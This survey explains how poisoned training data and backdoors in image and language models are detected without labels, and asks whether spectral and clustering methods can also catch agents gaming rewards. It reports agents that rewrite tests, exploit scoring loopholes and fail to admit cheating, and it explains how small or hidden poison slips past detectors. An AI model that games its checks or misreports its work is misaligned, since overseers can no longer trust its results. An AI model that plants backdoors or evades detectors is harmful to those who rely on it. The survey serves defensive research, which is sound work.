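# Unsupervised detection of poisoned training data, and whether the same methods can find gaming

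## Poisoned data, gaming, and detection without labels

Data poisoning means planting or altering training samples so that the model trained on them misbehaves. Security researchers have studied it for about twenty years, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms. Gaming, which much of the literature calls reward hacking, means getting a high score from an evaluation or reward signal without doing the intended task, and it needs no attacker. In both cases, a developer has a large set of samples, some of them bad, and doesn't know which. Several families of methods look for poison without that knowledge. It is much less clear whether they can also find gaming, and the answer depends a good deal on what "without labels" and "new" gaming mean.

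### Poison, backdoors and triggers

Some poisoning attacks degrade a model on everything, and the developer notices because accuracy falls. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger.

NIST credits the first backdoor attack to Gu and colleagues, who described it in *BadNets* (2017). They added altered copies of stop-sign pictures to the training data of a network that finds and classifies US traffic signs in photographs from a car. Each copy had a small yellow square pasted on and its label changed to "speed limit". On ordinary pictures the poisoned network averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for one trained on clean data, so a customer who tested it only on such pictures would have had no reason to reject it. When the yellow square was present, the network labelled 90.3% of stop signs as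 speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Language models can carry backdoors too. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in which a trigger phrase comes just before gibberish. The trained models write normally until the phrase appears, then produce gibberish.

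### Gaming

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run programs. Suppose a developer asks one to fix a bug, and the score depends on whether the tests pass. The agent rewrites the failing test instead of fixing the program. The tests pass and the score goes up, but the bug is still there.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents do this kind of thing. They altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, and told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of the tasks in a set drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% in the matching set of short programming puzzles.

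A cleaner definition comes from Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*. Their model must combine given numbers into an expression that hits a target. It receives one file for its answer and another, which it can also edit, containing the test. The proxy reward $R_{\text{proxy}}$ is 1 if the test passes. The true reward $R_{\text{true}}$ is 1 if the expression really hits the original target with the original numbers. Gaming is the case

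$$R_{\text{proxy}} = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad R_{\text{true}} = 0,$$

which a model can bring about by overwriting the test so that it always returns "True".

Other researchers define gaming by the agent's actions rather than the outcome. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit to the test files as gaming, even if the submitted code is correct, but does not count reading them. Flagging an agent that edits a test and also solves the problem is therefore correct under this definition but a false alarm under an outcome-based one, so the scores of two detectors tested on different datasets may not measure the same thing.

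The way evaluators score gaming can also affect a result more than the ability they are trying to measure. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considers neither number robust.

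### Where the two problems meet and part

In both data poisoning and gaming, a hidden subset of samples got their label or score for the wrong reason. For example, a picture is labeled "speed limit" because it contains a yellow square, or a test passes because the agent rewrote it. The usual performance checks don't detect either problem, since the poisoned network does well on clean data and the gamed run gets full marks.

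A single method for detecting both poisoning and gaming might work by examining a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes an input. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the traffic-sign network that became active if and only if the trigger was in the picture. If a model that relies on a wrong reason shows that kind of mark in its activations, one could look for the mark without knowing the reason. Gaming may also leave such a mark, but the traffic-sign result doesn't show that it does.

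Poisoning and gaming differ greatly in how they arise. An attacker who poisons data picks the trigger, usually repeats it across samples, and has strong reason to keep the samples few (Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the training text of their largest model). Gaming arises from optimisation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems doing something their designers had not expected, many of them cases of gaming. In one, a programmer rewarded an agent playing *Pokémon Red* for reaching screens it had not seen before, hoping that it would explore. The agent stayed in the starting town beside some animated flowers and water because their moving pixels kept producing "new" screens, a loophole nobody had created on purpose.

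Gaming also spreads through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Khalifa and colleagues first trained their models on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, which had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, a common way to clean such data, but this did not remove the cheats because they passed too. About 1.2% of the samples were gamed. After reinforcement learning, two of the models gamed more than 96% of the problems in the final evaluation. Others barely gamed at all, including Llama 3.1 8B, so the growth is not inevitable. The gamed samples are hard to classify as either poison or gaming, because they sit in the training data and corrupt the model much as poison would, but nobody planted them.

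Gaming rates vary widely among current models. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, they range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The security company Gray Swan found rates from 0.8% to 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. METR found gaming in every run on certain research-engineering tasks where the model could see the scoring function, according to Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*. A method that looks for rare anomalies is poorly suited to those tasks because gaming is not rare in them.

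### What counts as "without labels"

Labeling gaming takes a lot of work because someone has to read long records of what an agent did, and asking the agent instead is unreliable. According to NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Detectors that work without labels are therefore needed, but researchers use "without labels" for methods that rely on quite different amounts of help.

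In the strictest setting, the detector has only the data and the model trained on it. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) assumes a defender in nearly this position, who has downloaded a language model, doesn't know the trigger, the target class or the training details, and has no trusted clean model for comparison. Without labels, the detector has to rely on an assumption, typically that the bad samples are a minority and resemble each other more than they resemble the rest.

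A trusted set helps more. It is a small collection of samples, or a reference model, that the defender believes to be free of the bad behaviour. The detector learns from it what normal samples look like and flags departures. Clean agent runs are harder to obtain than clean photographs of stop signs, because bad runs can pass the check meant to exclude them, as the 1.2% in Khalifa and colleagues' filtered data did.

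One can also give the detector a comparison group, such as many attempts at the same task, and have it compare each attempt with the others. This doesn't require labels for the bad attempts, but someone has to arrange for the attempts to be comparable.

NIST describes a method called Activation Clustering, which groups training samples by their activations so that the backdoored ones end up in their own cluster. A person can then identify the backdoored cluster by inspecting a few samples from each. These judgements are technically labels, but a dataset of a million samples might need only about ten.

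A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave six models a fixed prompt to classify records as gaming or clean. The judge gets no labelled examples, but the prompt specifies what to look for, and the model's training text very likely included descriptions of gaming. The judge therefore has much more information about gaming than an outlier test does.

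Training a detector on labelled examples doesn't count as detection without labels. It is still a useful baseline, because such a detector may also miss kinds of gaming that its examples don't include.

### What counts as "unseen"

A claim that a detector works on unseen attacks can mean at least five things, and they are not equally hard.

The mildest change in the attack is a new trigger that works by the same mechanism. For example, a detector developed on yellow squares might face the attack in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), which stamps a white three-by-three-pixel square into the corner of each picture and changes the label.

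*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) distinguishes dirty-label attacks, where the attacker changes the label, from clean-label attacks, where the label stays correct. It also separates static triggers from dynamic ones, which vary with the sample. A detector that looks for mismatches between picture and label cannot detect clean-label attacks, and one that looks for a repeated patch may miss a dynamic trigger.

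A detector may be applied to a new task, as when one fitted on arithmetic puzzles is used on records of software repair. It may also be applied to a new model, which matters because models game in different ways. On one of the ImpossibleBench sets, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating by editing tests, while GPT-5 and o3 spread theirs over four methods, each accounting for more than 14%.

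The loophole itself can also be new to the detector. A detector that checks for edits to test files will miss another of the four methods, in which the agent returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison in the test succeeds. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) adds examples from software tasks, such as searching the web for the published fix or altering the program that runs the tests. This kind of novelty is arguably the most important for gaming, because developers can already patch a loophole they know about or write a rule for it.

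Experiments often change several of these at once. Quan and colleagues trained detectors on some datasets and tested them on an entirely held-out one. This is much better than a random split, where recurring templates can reveal the answer. But the datasets can differ in task, gaming model, loophole and format all at once, so when a detector fails, it is hard to tell which difference caused the failure.

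A detector that uses no labels still reflects its designers' assumptions about what to detect. They chose which numbers to look at and where to set the threshold, usually with particular attacks in mind.

### Reading a detector's score

Besides activations, the detectors use two quantities from training, the loss and the gradient. The loss measures how far the model's output on a sample is from the answer in the training data, and training works by lowering it. The gradient is the direction of change in the model's parameters that changes the loss fastest. A per-sample gradient therefore describes how one training sample pushes the model's parameters.

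Researchers mostly report results as AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad sample a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The false-positive rate is the share of good samples that the detector wrongly flags, and it depends on the score threshold for flagging. In *RH-Detect*, the judges Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had nearly identical AUROCs, 0.962 and 0.960, but at the same threshold Qwen wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean records and Gemini 2.2%. GPT-5 Nano had an AUROC of 0.817 but wrongly flagged 35.3% of clean records.

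A person reviewing the flags wants to know how many are correct. Neither number measures this, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of samples that are bad to begin with. Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad samples at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Data | Bad samples flagged | Good samples flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 samples, 250 poisoned | about 237 | about 9,998 | 2.3% |
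| 1,000,000 samples, 50,000 poisoned | 47,500 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 10,000 agent runs, 2,000 gamed | 1,900 | 80 | 96% |

With 250 poisoned samples, the detector raises about 10,235 flags, nearly all of them false alarms. The false-positive rate would have to be about forty times lower, at roughly 0.024%, for even half of the flags to be right. The middle row uses a poisoning rate of 5%, the lowest of the three rates in the white-square experiments (5%, 10% and 20%). A detector that looks quite usable at these laboratory rates can be close to useless against a careful attacker who poisons a much smaller share of the data.

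The agent runs may be the easy case for a judge that reads each run separately. For an outlier test, the 95% is doubtful, because the test measures distance from the bulk of the data, and gamed runs are part of that bulk when they make up one run in five. If a model games 96% of its problems, its honest runs are the outliers.

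## Theory: when an outlier test can work

An outlier test begins with a list of numbers for each sample, usually the activations at one layer of the model, and treats them as the coordinates of a point. The good samples form a cloud, and the test relies on the bad ones lying away from it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses an argument from robust statistics, which deals with contaminated data, to show when this should work against backdoors. Gaming could break several of the argument's conditions.

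### Distance from the centre is not enough

Suppose there are 5,000 samples with 512 activations each. In the good samples, each activation is drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1. The bad samples vary in the same way, but their mean lies a distance D = 6 standard deviations from the good mean.

Even a shift of 6 hardly affects how far a sample lies from the centre. A good sample has 512 small random deviations, which together give a distance of about √512, or 22.6. For a bad sample the distance is about √(512 + 36), or 23.4. Distances vary by about 0.7 from one sample to the next, so the two groups overlap heavily. Measuring along a random direction is worse, because the shift along that direction is typically only about 0.27. Tran and colleagues tried both measurements on poisoned images and found them insufficient.

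The groups are six standard deviations apart along the direction of the shift and barely overlap there, but that direction is hard to find. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) describe this difficulty more generally in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*: in high dimensions, one cannot identify outliers one at a time, even when together they move the mean a long way.

### The variance argument

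Variance gives the direction away. Let e be the fraction of samples that are bad. The mean of all the samples then lies a distance eD from the good group's mean and (1−e)D from the bad group's. Variance is the average squared distance from the overall mean, so along the direction of the shift the gap between the groups adds

$$(1-e)(eD)^2 + e\big((1-e)D\big)^2 = e(1-e)D^2$$

to the variance of 1 that each group already has. At right angles to the shift, the two means coincide and the variance stays at 1. The direction of greatest variance is therefore the direction of the shift, and a computer can find it without knowing which samples are bad. Each sample's outlier score is then its squared distance from the overall mean along that direction.

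If 5% of the samples are bad, they add 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 1.71 to the variance in one direction. The total variance is then 2.71 in that direction and 1 in each of the other 511. Along that direction, the mean of the good samples is 0.3 from the overall mean, and the mean of the bad samples is 5.7 from it on the opposite side.

Tran and colleagues prove a version that doesn't assume bell curves. If neither group has variance above σ² in any direction, and e is below one half, the test separates the groups whenever D² is at least 6σ²/e. When e is 5%, D must be at least about 11σ, so their guarantee doesn't cover the example. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they did not try to find the best constant.

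Robust statisticians use the argument to estimate the mean despite the bad samples. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave the first efficient methods whose error depends on the share of bad samples but not on the number of dimensions. If no direction has unusual variance, then e(1−e)D² is small, so the bad group's effect on the mean, eD, must also be small. Some bad samples may remain, which is acceptable for estimating the mean but not for finding poison or gaming.

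### How few bad samples the test can find

The figure of 1.71 assumes an unlimited number of samples. With only 5,000 samples in 512 dimensions, chance makes some directions look more variable than they are. Even with no bad samples, the largest measured variance would be about 1.74 instead of 1.

Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved that a real excess in variance stands out only if it exceeds the square root of the ratio of dimensions to samples, which here is √(512/5,000) = 0.32. Below that threshold, the largest measured variance settles at 1.74, the same as in clean data. At 5% bad samples it would be about 2.87, well above the clean-data value. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché had earlier found such a threshold for complex Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample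 covariance matrices*.

Setting e(1−e) × 36 equal to 0.32 gives e of roughly 0.9%, or 45 samples. This figure is approximate because Baik and Silverstein's model assumes a single population with a few unusual directions rather than a mixture of two groups, and their result holds in the limit of large samples. The threshold applies to this test and not necessarily to others.

With 30 bad samples, then, the test would return a direction that is mostly noise, even though those 30 would lie six standard deviations from the rest along the right direction. A few labels can help more than thousands of unlabelled samples. Ten labelled bad samples would be enough to find the right direction roughly, since the difference between their mean and the mean of the other samples gives a direction along which the groups are about 3.9 standard deviations apart.

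When e is small, the test needs about √(dn)/D² bad samples, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of samples, so the number needed grows with the dataset. With a million samples and D = 6, it would need about 630, and would miss the 250 poisoned documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues. A larger dataset therefore helps an attacker who needs only a fixed number of samples. Gaming comes from a model's habits, so it tends to make up a roughly constant share of the model's runs, and more data makes it easier to detect.

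### The minority assumption

The expression e(1−e)D² has the same value at e = 5% and e = 95%, so the direction is just as easy to find when 95% of the samples are bad. But the overall mean then lies inside the bad group, so the good samples get the high scores.

| Share bad | Bad samples of 5,000 | Added variance | Bad group's distance from overall mean | Good group's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
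| 0.5% | 25 | 0.18 (hidden by noise) | 5.97 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 250 | 1.71 | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 5.76 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2,500 | 9.00 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 4,750 | 1.71 | 0.3 | 5.7 |

At 50% the added variance is at its largest and the outlier score is useless, because both groups lie equally far from the mean.

Robust statistics explicitly assumes that corrupted samples are a minority. In Diakonikolas and Kane's main model, an adversary may inspect all the samples and replace fewer than half of them with arbitrary data. An adversary who controlled half could place an exact copy of the good samples elsewhere in the data space, and nothing in the data would show which set was the original.

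Poison usually meets this assumption, but gaming meets it only for some models and tasks, and without labels a developer doesn't know beforehand which ones. Methods that sort samples into clusters and label the smaller cluster as bad have the same weakness.

### What else the samples must look like

The example also assumed that good samples vary equally in every direction, but real activations don't. Suppose half of an agent's runs are in Python and half in JavaScript, and the two halves are 3 apart. That harmless difference adds 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 to the variance, more than the 1.71 from the bad samples, so the test would separate the runs by programming language instead of by gaming. Any even split into halves more than 2.6 apart would hide the 5% of gamed runs in the same way. One could then check the second most variable direction, but in real data, the direction that separates gamed runs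 might be the fiftieth.

A trusted set helps because it shows how much variance to expect in each direction. Pictures of one kind of object are also fairly alike, but agent runs differ in task, length and tools, so this condition is probably harder to meet for gaming than for the image backdoors on which researchers developed the test.

Diakonikolas and Kane show that some assumption about the good data is unavoidable. Their example is a quantity that equals its own mean with a small probability and otherwise almost never takes the same value twice. With clean samples, one can find the mean by waiting for a value to repeat. But an adversary who can replace that small fraction of samples can remove the repeats, and then no method can recover the mean.

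The bad samples must also resemble each other. Suppose the 250 bad samples come from six unrelated methods of gaming, each of which shifts the activations in its own direction. Each method accounts for 0.83% of the data and adds about 0.30 to the variance, just under the threshold of 0.32, so the test misses all of them. With four methods, each adds about 0.45 and is barely detectable. GPT-5 used four methods on one ImpossibleBench set. It would take an experiment to find out whether they would shift its activations in four directions or in one shared "cheating" direction, which would be easier to detect.

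Finally, an outlier test can work only if there is a shift to detect. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poison that lies so close to the clean images in activation space that the spectral test found none of it in most cases.

### A trigger or just a feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a defender can do very little without assumptions about the data or the attack, because a trigger is indistinguishable from an ordinary feature of the data. They support this with examples but don't prove it.

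In one example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels correct. A model trained on the result was more likely to answer "cat" when a picture contained a hat. Yet a collection in which some cats happen to wear hats could look the same without any attacker. In another example, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball". Any reason for a detector to flag the hats but not the tennis balls has to come from outside the data.

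Loopholes are more like the tennis ball than the hat, because they already exist and the model learns to use them, so the argument applies at least as strongly to gaming. For example, an agent that edits a test is gaming if the user wanted the bug fixed, but not if the user wanted the test updated. In Khalifa and colleagues' definition, the true reward captures what the user wanted, but unlabelled data contain only the proxy reward. A reader can often tell what the user wanted from the instructions in a record, but an outlier score doesn't use them in that way.

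Since every defence needs an assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues list the ones that existing defences make, often without stating them:

- Poisoned and clean samples lie apart in the model's activations.
- The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch.
- Training on poisoned samples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones.
- The clean data contain enough widely shared features that a model could do without any small group of samples.

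An attacker who knows which assumption a defence makes can try to violate it. Gaming may violate the assumption about accuracy even if no one intends it to, because training on gamed samples does improve accuracy when accuracy is measured by the flawed test.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on samples with a given feature when the training set contains k other samples with that feature. The feature's strength at k is g(k+1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more such sample. The trigger of a successful backdoor must be strong at some k, because the model's response to it rises from low with no poisoned samples to high with all of them.

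They checked the assumption in eight poisoning experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures. For each experiment, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. In seven, the strength measure distinguished poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of at least 0.97. The calculation used the true list of poisoned images, so it was not yet a detector. In the remaining experiment, with 5% poison, the AUROC was only 0.61. Half of the poison was more than enough for the models to learn the trigger, so one more poisoned image changed nothing and the strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised the AUROC to 0.99.

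Common gaming would probably cause the same failure, because one more gamed sample hardly changes a model that already games most problems. The assumption is more plausible early in training, as in Khalifa and colleagues' first round, where 1.2% of the samples were gamed.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Khaddaj and colleagues assume an attacker who can only change the training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key, which lets the company change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly.

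"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results. The weaker one assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, every training procedure has a way to plant a backdoor such that nobody who lacks the key and can only query the models can tell the backdoored model from the original in a feasible amount of time. The stronger result applies to simple networks with one hidden layer of random features, and assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For these networks, no efficient algorithm, including any spectral test, can tell a backdoored network from a clean one, even given all the weights and the training data.

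These results depend on a malicious trainer. In the stronger result, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An attacker who can only poison the data has less power, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect backdoors planted that way to be detectable.

The theorems rule out a test that catches every hidden behaviour in every model, but they are not evidence that gaming in particular is hard to detect. Gaming involves no secret key, and nobody rigs the random numbers. It also doesn't fit the definition of undetectability, under which a backdoored model must look just like one that honest training would have produced. Honest training does produce a model that learns to game a flawed reward, so there is no clean counterpart to compare it with.

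Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data cannot install a backdoor rule that is too hard for anyone to learn. If training on some number of labelled examples installs a rule for when the backdoor should fire, then training is a way to learn that rule from that many examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can therefore run the same training and learn the rule about as accurately.

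Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the attacker's key was a single secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the key made the rule cryptographically hard.

The defender in this proof has labelled examples of the trigger, which an unsupervised detector lacks. A similar result may hold for gaming. If a model can learn when to cheat from a certain number of examples, a trained detector could perhaps learn to recognise those situations from about as many. The proof doesn't establish this for reinforcement learning, because it requires the training inputs to come from one fixed distribution, and in reinforcement learning the model's own attempts change as it learns.

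### When defence is possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, allow the attacker to change the model in any way but give the defender an easier job. The defender must decide whether one particular input activates the backdoor. They set this up as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions, each of which answers 0 or 1.
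2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost always if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers, so it measures how flexible the class is.

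The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function from a small sample of its own answers. Because the sample is small, it probably contains none of the altered inputs, so the relearned function predicts what the original would have answered on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the function's actual answer. With the constants in the proof sketch, the chance of error is about 1.5% for a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million.

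Gaming falls far outside this regime. If a model games 1% of its tasks, ε is about 0.01, so the VC dimension would have to be far below 100, but large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions. The guarantee covers rare deviations in simple classes of functions, and gaming frequent enough to worry a developer is too common for it to apply.

When computing time is limited, an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class, but none exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers roughly everything a program of reasonable length can compute. The negative result assumes that one-way functions exist, as does a strong form of program scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their scrambled construction, although a trained network could be hard to read in a looser sense.

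They also found a defence that involves no learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If a tree has few leaves, a random input seldom reaches a very deep one. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one, so the defender can check the depth of the leaf that the suspicious input reaches. They call such a defence mechanistic because it is based on how the function computed its output.

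This resembles looking for unusual activations, but a counterexample by Thomas Read shows that it can fail. He wrote a logical formula with a backdoor triggered by exactly one input. On random data, every gate in the formula receives each combination of its inputs at least one time in eight, so no single gate behaves unusually when the backdoor fires. A detector that examines the parts of a network separately could miss such a backdoor.

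Defence is possible only if the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which was which. Gaming happens wherever the reward is flawed and the model has learned to exploit the flaw, so the occasions for it are neither random nor chosen by an attacker.

Christiano and colleagues discuss this gap for a related worry, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves cooperatively only when subtle cues indicate that it is in training. They find defences based on relearning unsatisfying there, because a similar learning process produced the bad behaviour. The objection also applies to gaming. Several new models trained on the outputs of a model that games may well learn to game too, and a majority vote among them would then approve the cheating.

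They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences and about giving the defender more information. In their scrambled-circuit construction, a defender who had the original key could easily find the trigger. A developer worried about gaming is in a better position than the defender in their game, because the developer has access to the reward function, the training runs and earlier versions of the model.

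## Planted poison: outliers among activations

Only experiments can show whether real activations meet the conditions of the variance argument, and nearly all these experiments share one design. Researchers plant their own poison in a clean dataset and train a network on the mixture. They give the detector the network and the data but not the list of poisoned samples, then use the list to count how many it found. Many also delete the flagged samples, train a new network on the rest, and check how often the trigger still works. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a shared toolkit for such tests, reports 11,492 attack-defence pairings.

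Planting the poison gives exact counts, which are hard to get for gaming. But the researchers hide the list of poisoned examples only from the detector, and can consult it when they choose settings. Tran and colleagues, for example, report results from one late layer because their method removed the most poison there on average. A defender without the list couldn't choose a layer that way, so published recovery figures are probably somewhat better than a defender would get.

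### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues call their method spectral signatures. It turns the variance argument into a procedure:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset, poison included.
2. Take all the samples that carry one label and record their activations at a late layer.
3. Subtract the average, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero.
4. Find the direction in which the centred points vary most (the top singular vector).
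5. Score each sample by its squared distance from zero along that direction.
6. Remove the samples with the highest scores.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

Suppose an attacker puts a small mark on pictures of planes and labels them "bird". The network can only learn to answer "bird" for these planes by relying on the mark, so training should make the mark prominent in the late layers. The marked planes' activations there should then be outliers among those of all samples labelled "bird". Looking for outliers failed on raw pixels, where no training has amplified the mark.

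Tran and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures in each of its ten classes. They added 250 or 500 wrongly labelled pictures to one class, each marked with a single pixel, an X or an L. With 500 added, the method left 0 to 7 poisoned pictures in the eight cases they highlight. With 250, it left 0 to 24 in seven cases and 57 in the eighth, where the trigger had worked least well. Even 57 were too few to keep the backdoor working. After retraining, the trigger succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 74.2%, while a network trained only on clean data made the same mistake 1.2% of the time.

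They also merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to test whether variety among the clean samples would hide the poison. The method still removed every marked car planted among the pets in all eight runs. This is weaker evidence that the method would find gaming than it looks, because a network that only has to answer "pet" doesn't need to keep cats and dogs apart in its late layers. A coding agent has to treat Python and JavaScript differently, so its activations probably preserve that difference.

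The defender supplies an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples, and the method removes 1.5 times that many from every class. With a bound of 500, it discards 750 pictures from each of ten classes. At least 7,000 of those 7,500 pictures are clean. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) reports losses of about 7,000 to 14,000 clean samples. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed despite such losses.

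### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, sort activations into groups instead of scoring them along one direction. They too train a network on the suspect data and examine one label at a time. They reduce each sample's activations in the last hidden layer to ten numbers using independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another.

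The k-means algorithm then divides the samples into two clusters. It places two centres, then alternates between assigning each sample to the nearer centre and moving each centre to the average of its samples, until the assignments stop changing. If the attacker has poisoned less than half of the class, the smaller cluster is suspect.

| Dataset | Trigger | Share poisoned | Samples sorted correctly |
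|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Inverted pixels in a corner | 10% | 99.97% |
| LISA (traffic signs) | Picture of a sticky note on a stop sign | 15% and 33% | 100% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | "travelerthehorse" at the end of the review | 10% | 100% |

Clustering the raw pixels of the digits sorted only 58.6% of them correctly, which again suggests that the method's success depends largely on the network's training. The conditions were easy, though, because each trigger was a fixed mark and the poison was plentiful. Chen and colleagues could not backdoor the traffic-sign network when they poisoned 10% or less of the target class.

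K-means used this way returns two clusters whether or not the data contain poison, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also notes. Finding a smaller cluster is therefore no evidence of an attack. Chen and colleagues tried several ways to tell a poisoned split from a harmless one.

One can compare the sizes of the clusters. In the poisoned classes, the smaller cluster's share of the examples was about the same as the share that had been planted. Most clean classes split roughly in half, but two of the ten split 70/30.

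The silhouette score measures how much closer samples lie to their own cluster than to the other one. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 in poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 in clean ones, so Chen and colleagues suggested a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15. The score worked poorly in two later papers. *Check Your Other Door!* (2021) poisoned CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.4% and got scores between 0.307 and 0.343 for all ten classes, so the poisoned class didn't stand out. The suggested cut-off would have flagged every class as poisoned, although the scores aren't strictly comparable, because this paper compressed the activations to two numbers instead of ten. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied the score to triggers found in ordinary networks, where nobody had planted them. The scores of image sets with and without triggered pictures overlapped, and many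 clean sets scored higher than triggered ones. Gaming also exploits flaws that nobody planted, so this is perhaps the more relevant failure.

The most effective check was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and then use it to classify the removed samples. A network that has never learned the trigger should still classify a stop sign with a sticky note on it as a stop sign. The new network assigned the attacker's label to at most 5% of the samples in poisoned clusters, while 57% to 100% of the samples in clean clusters kept their original label. But this check relies on each poisoned sample having a true class that the new network can identify. A gamed run has only its score, so a developer would need some other way to find out what score it deserved.

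A person can also inspect the clusters directly. In the film reviews, the smaller cluster held 479 reviews. An automatic summary of its vocabulary listed a shortened form of the trigger alongside "good" and "fun", which are strange words for supposedly negative reviews.

### SPECTRE

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, showed that an attacker can do a lot of damage with less poison than spectral signatures can detect. They planted marked pictures of trucks among CIFAR-10's 5,000 deer, then compared the defences by how often the trigger still worked after removal and retraining:

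| Poison planted | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 pictures, one pixel | 94% | 0.4% | 82% | 0% |
| 250 pictures, one pixel | 89% | 88% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 125 pictures, one pixel | 63% | 83% | 84% | 0% |
| 500 pictures, three different pixels | 99% | 97% | 96% | 0% |

With 125 poisoned pictures, the older methods did worse than no defence. Spectral signatures removed clean pictures of deer and left the poisoned ones in place. Clustering did badly even though the researchers used the true labels to help choose a cluster.

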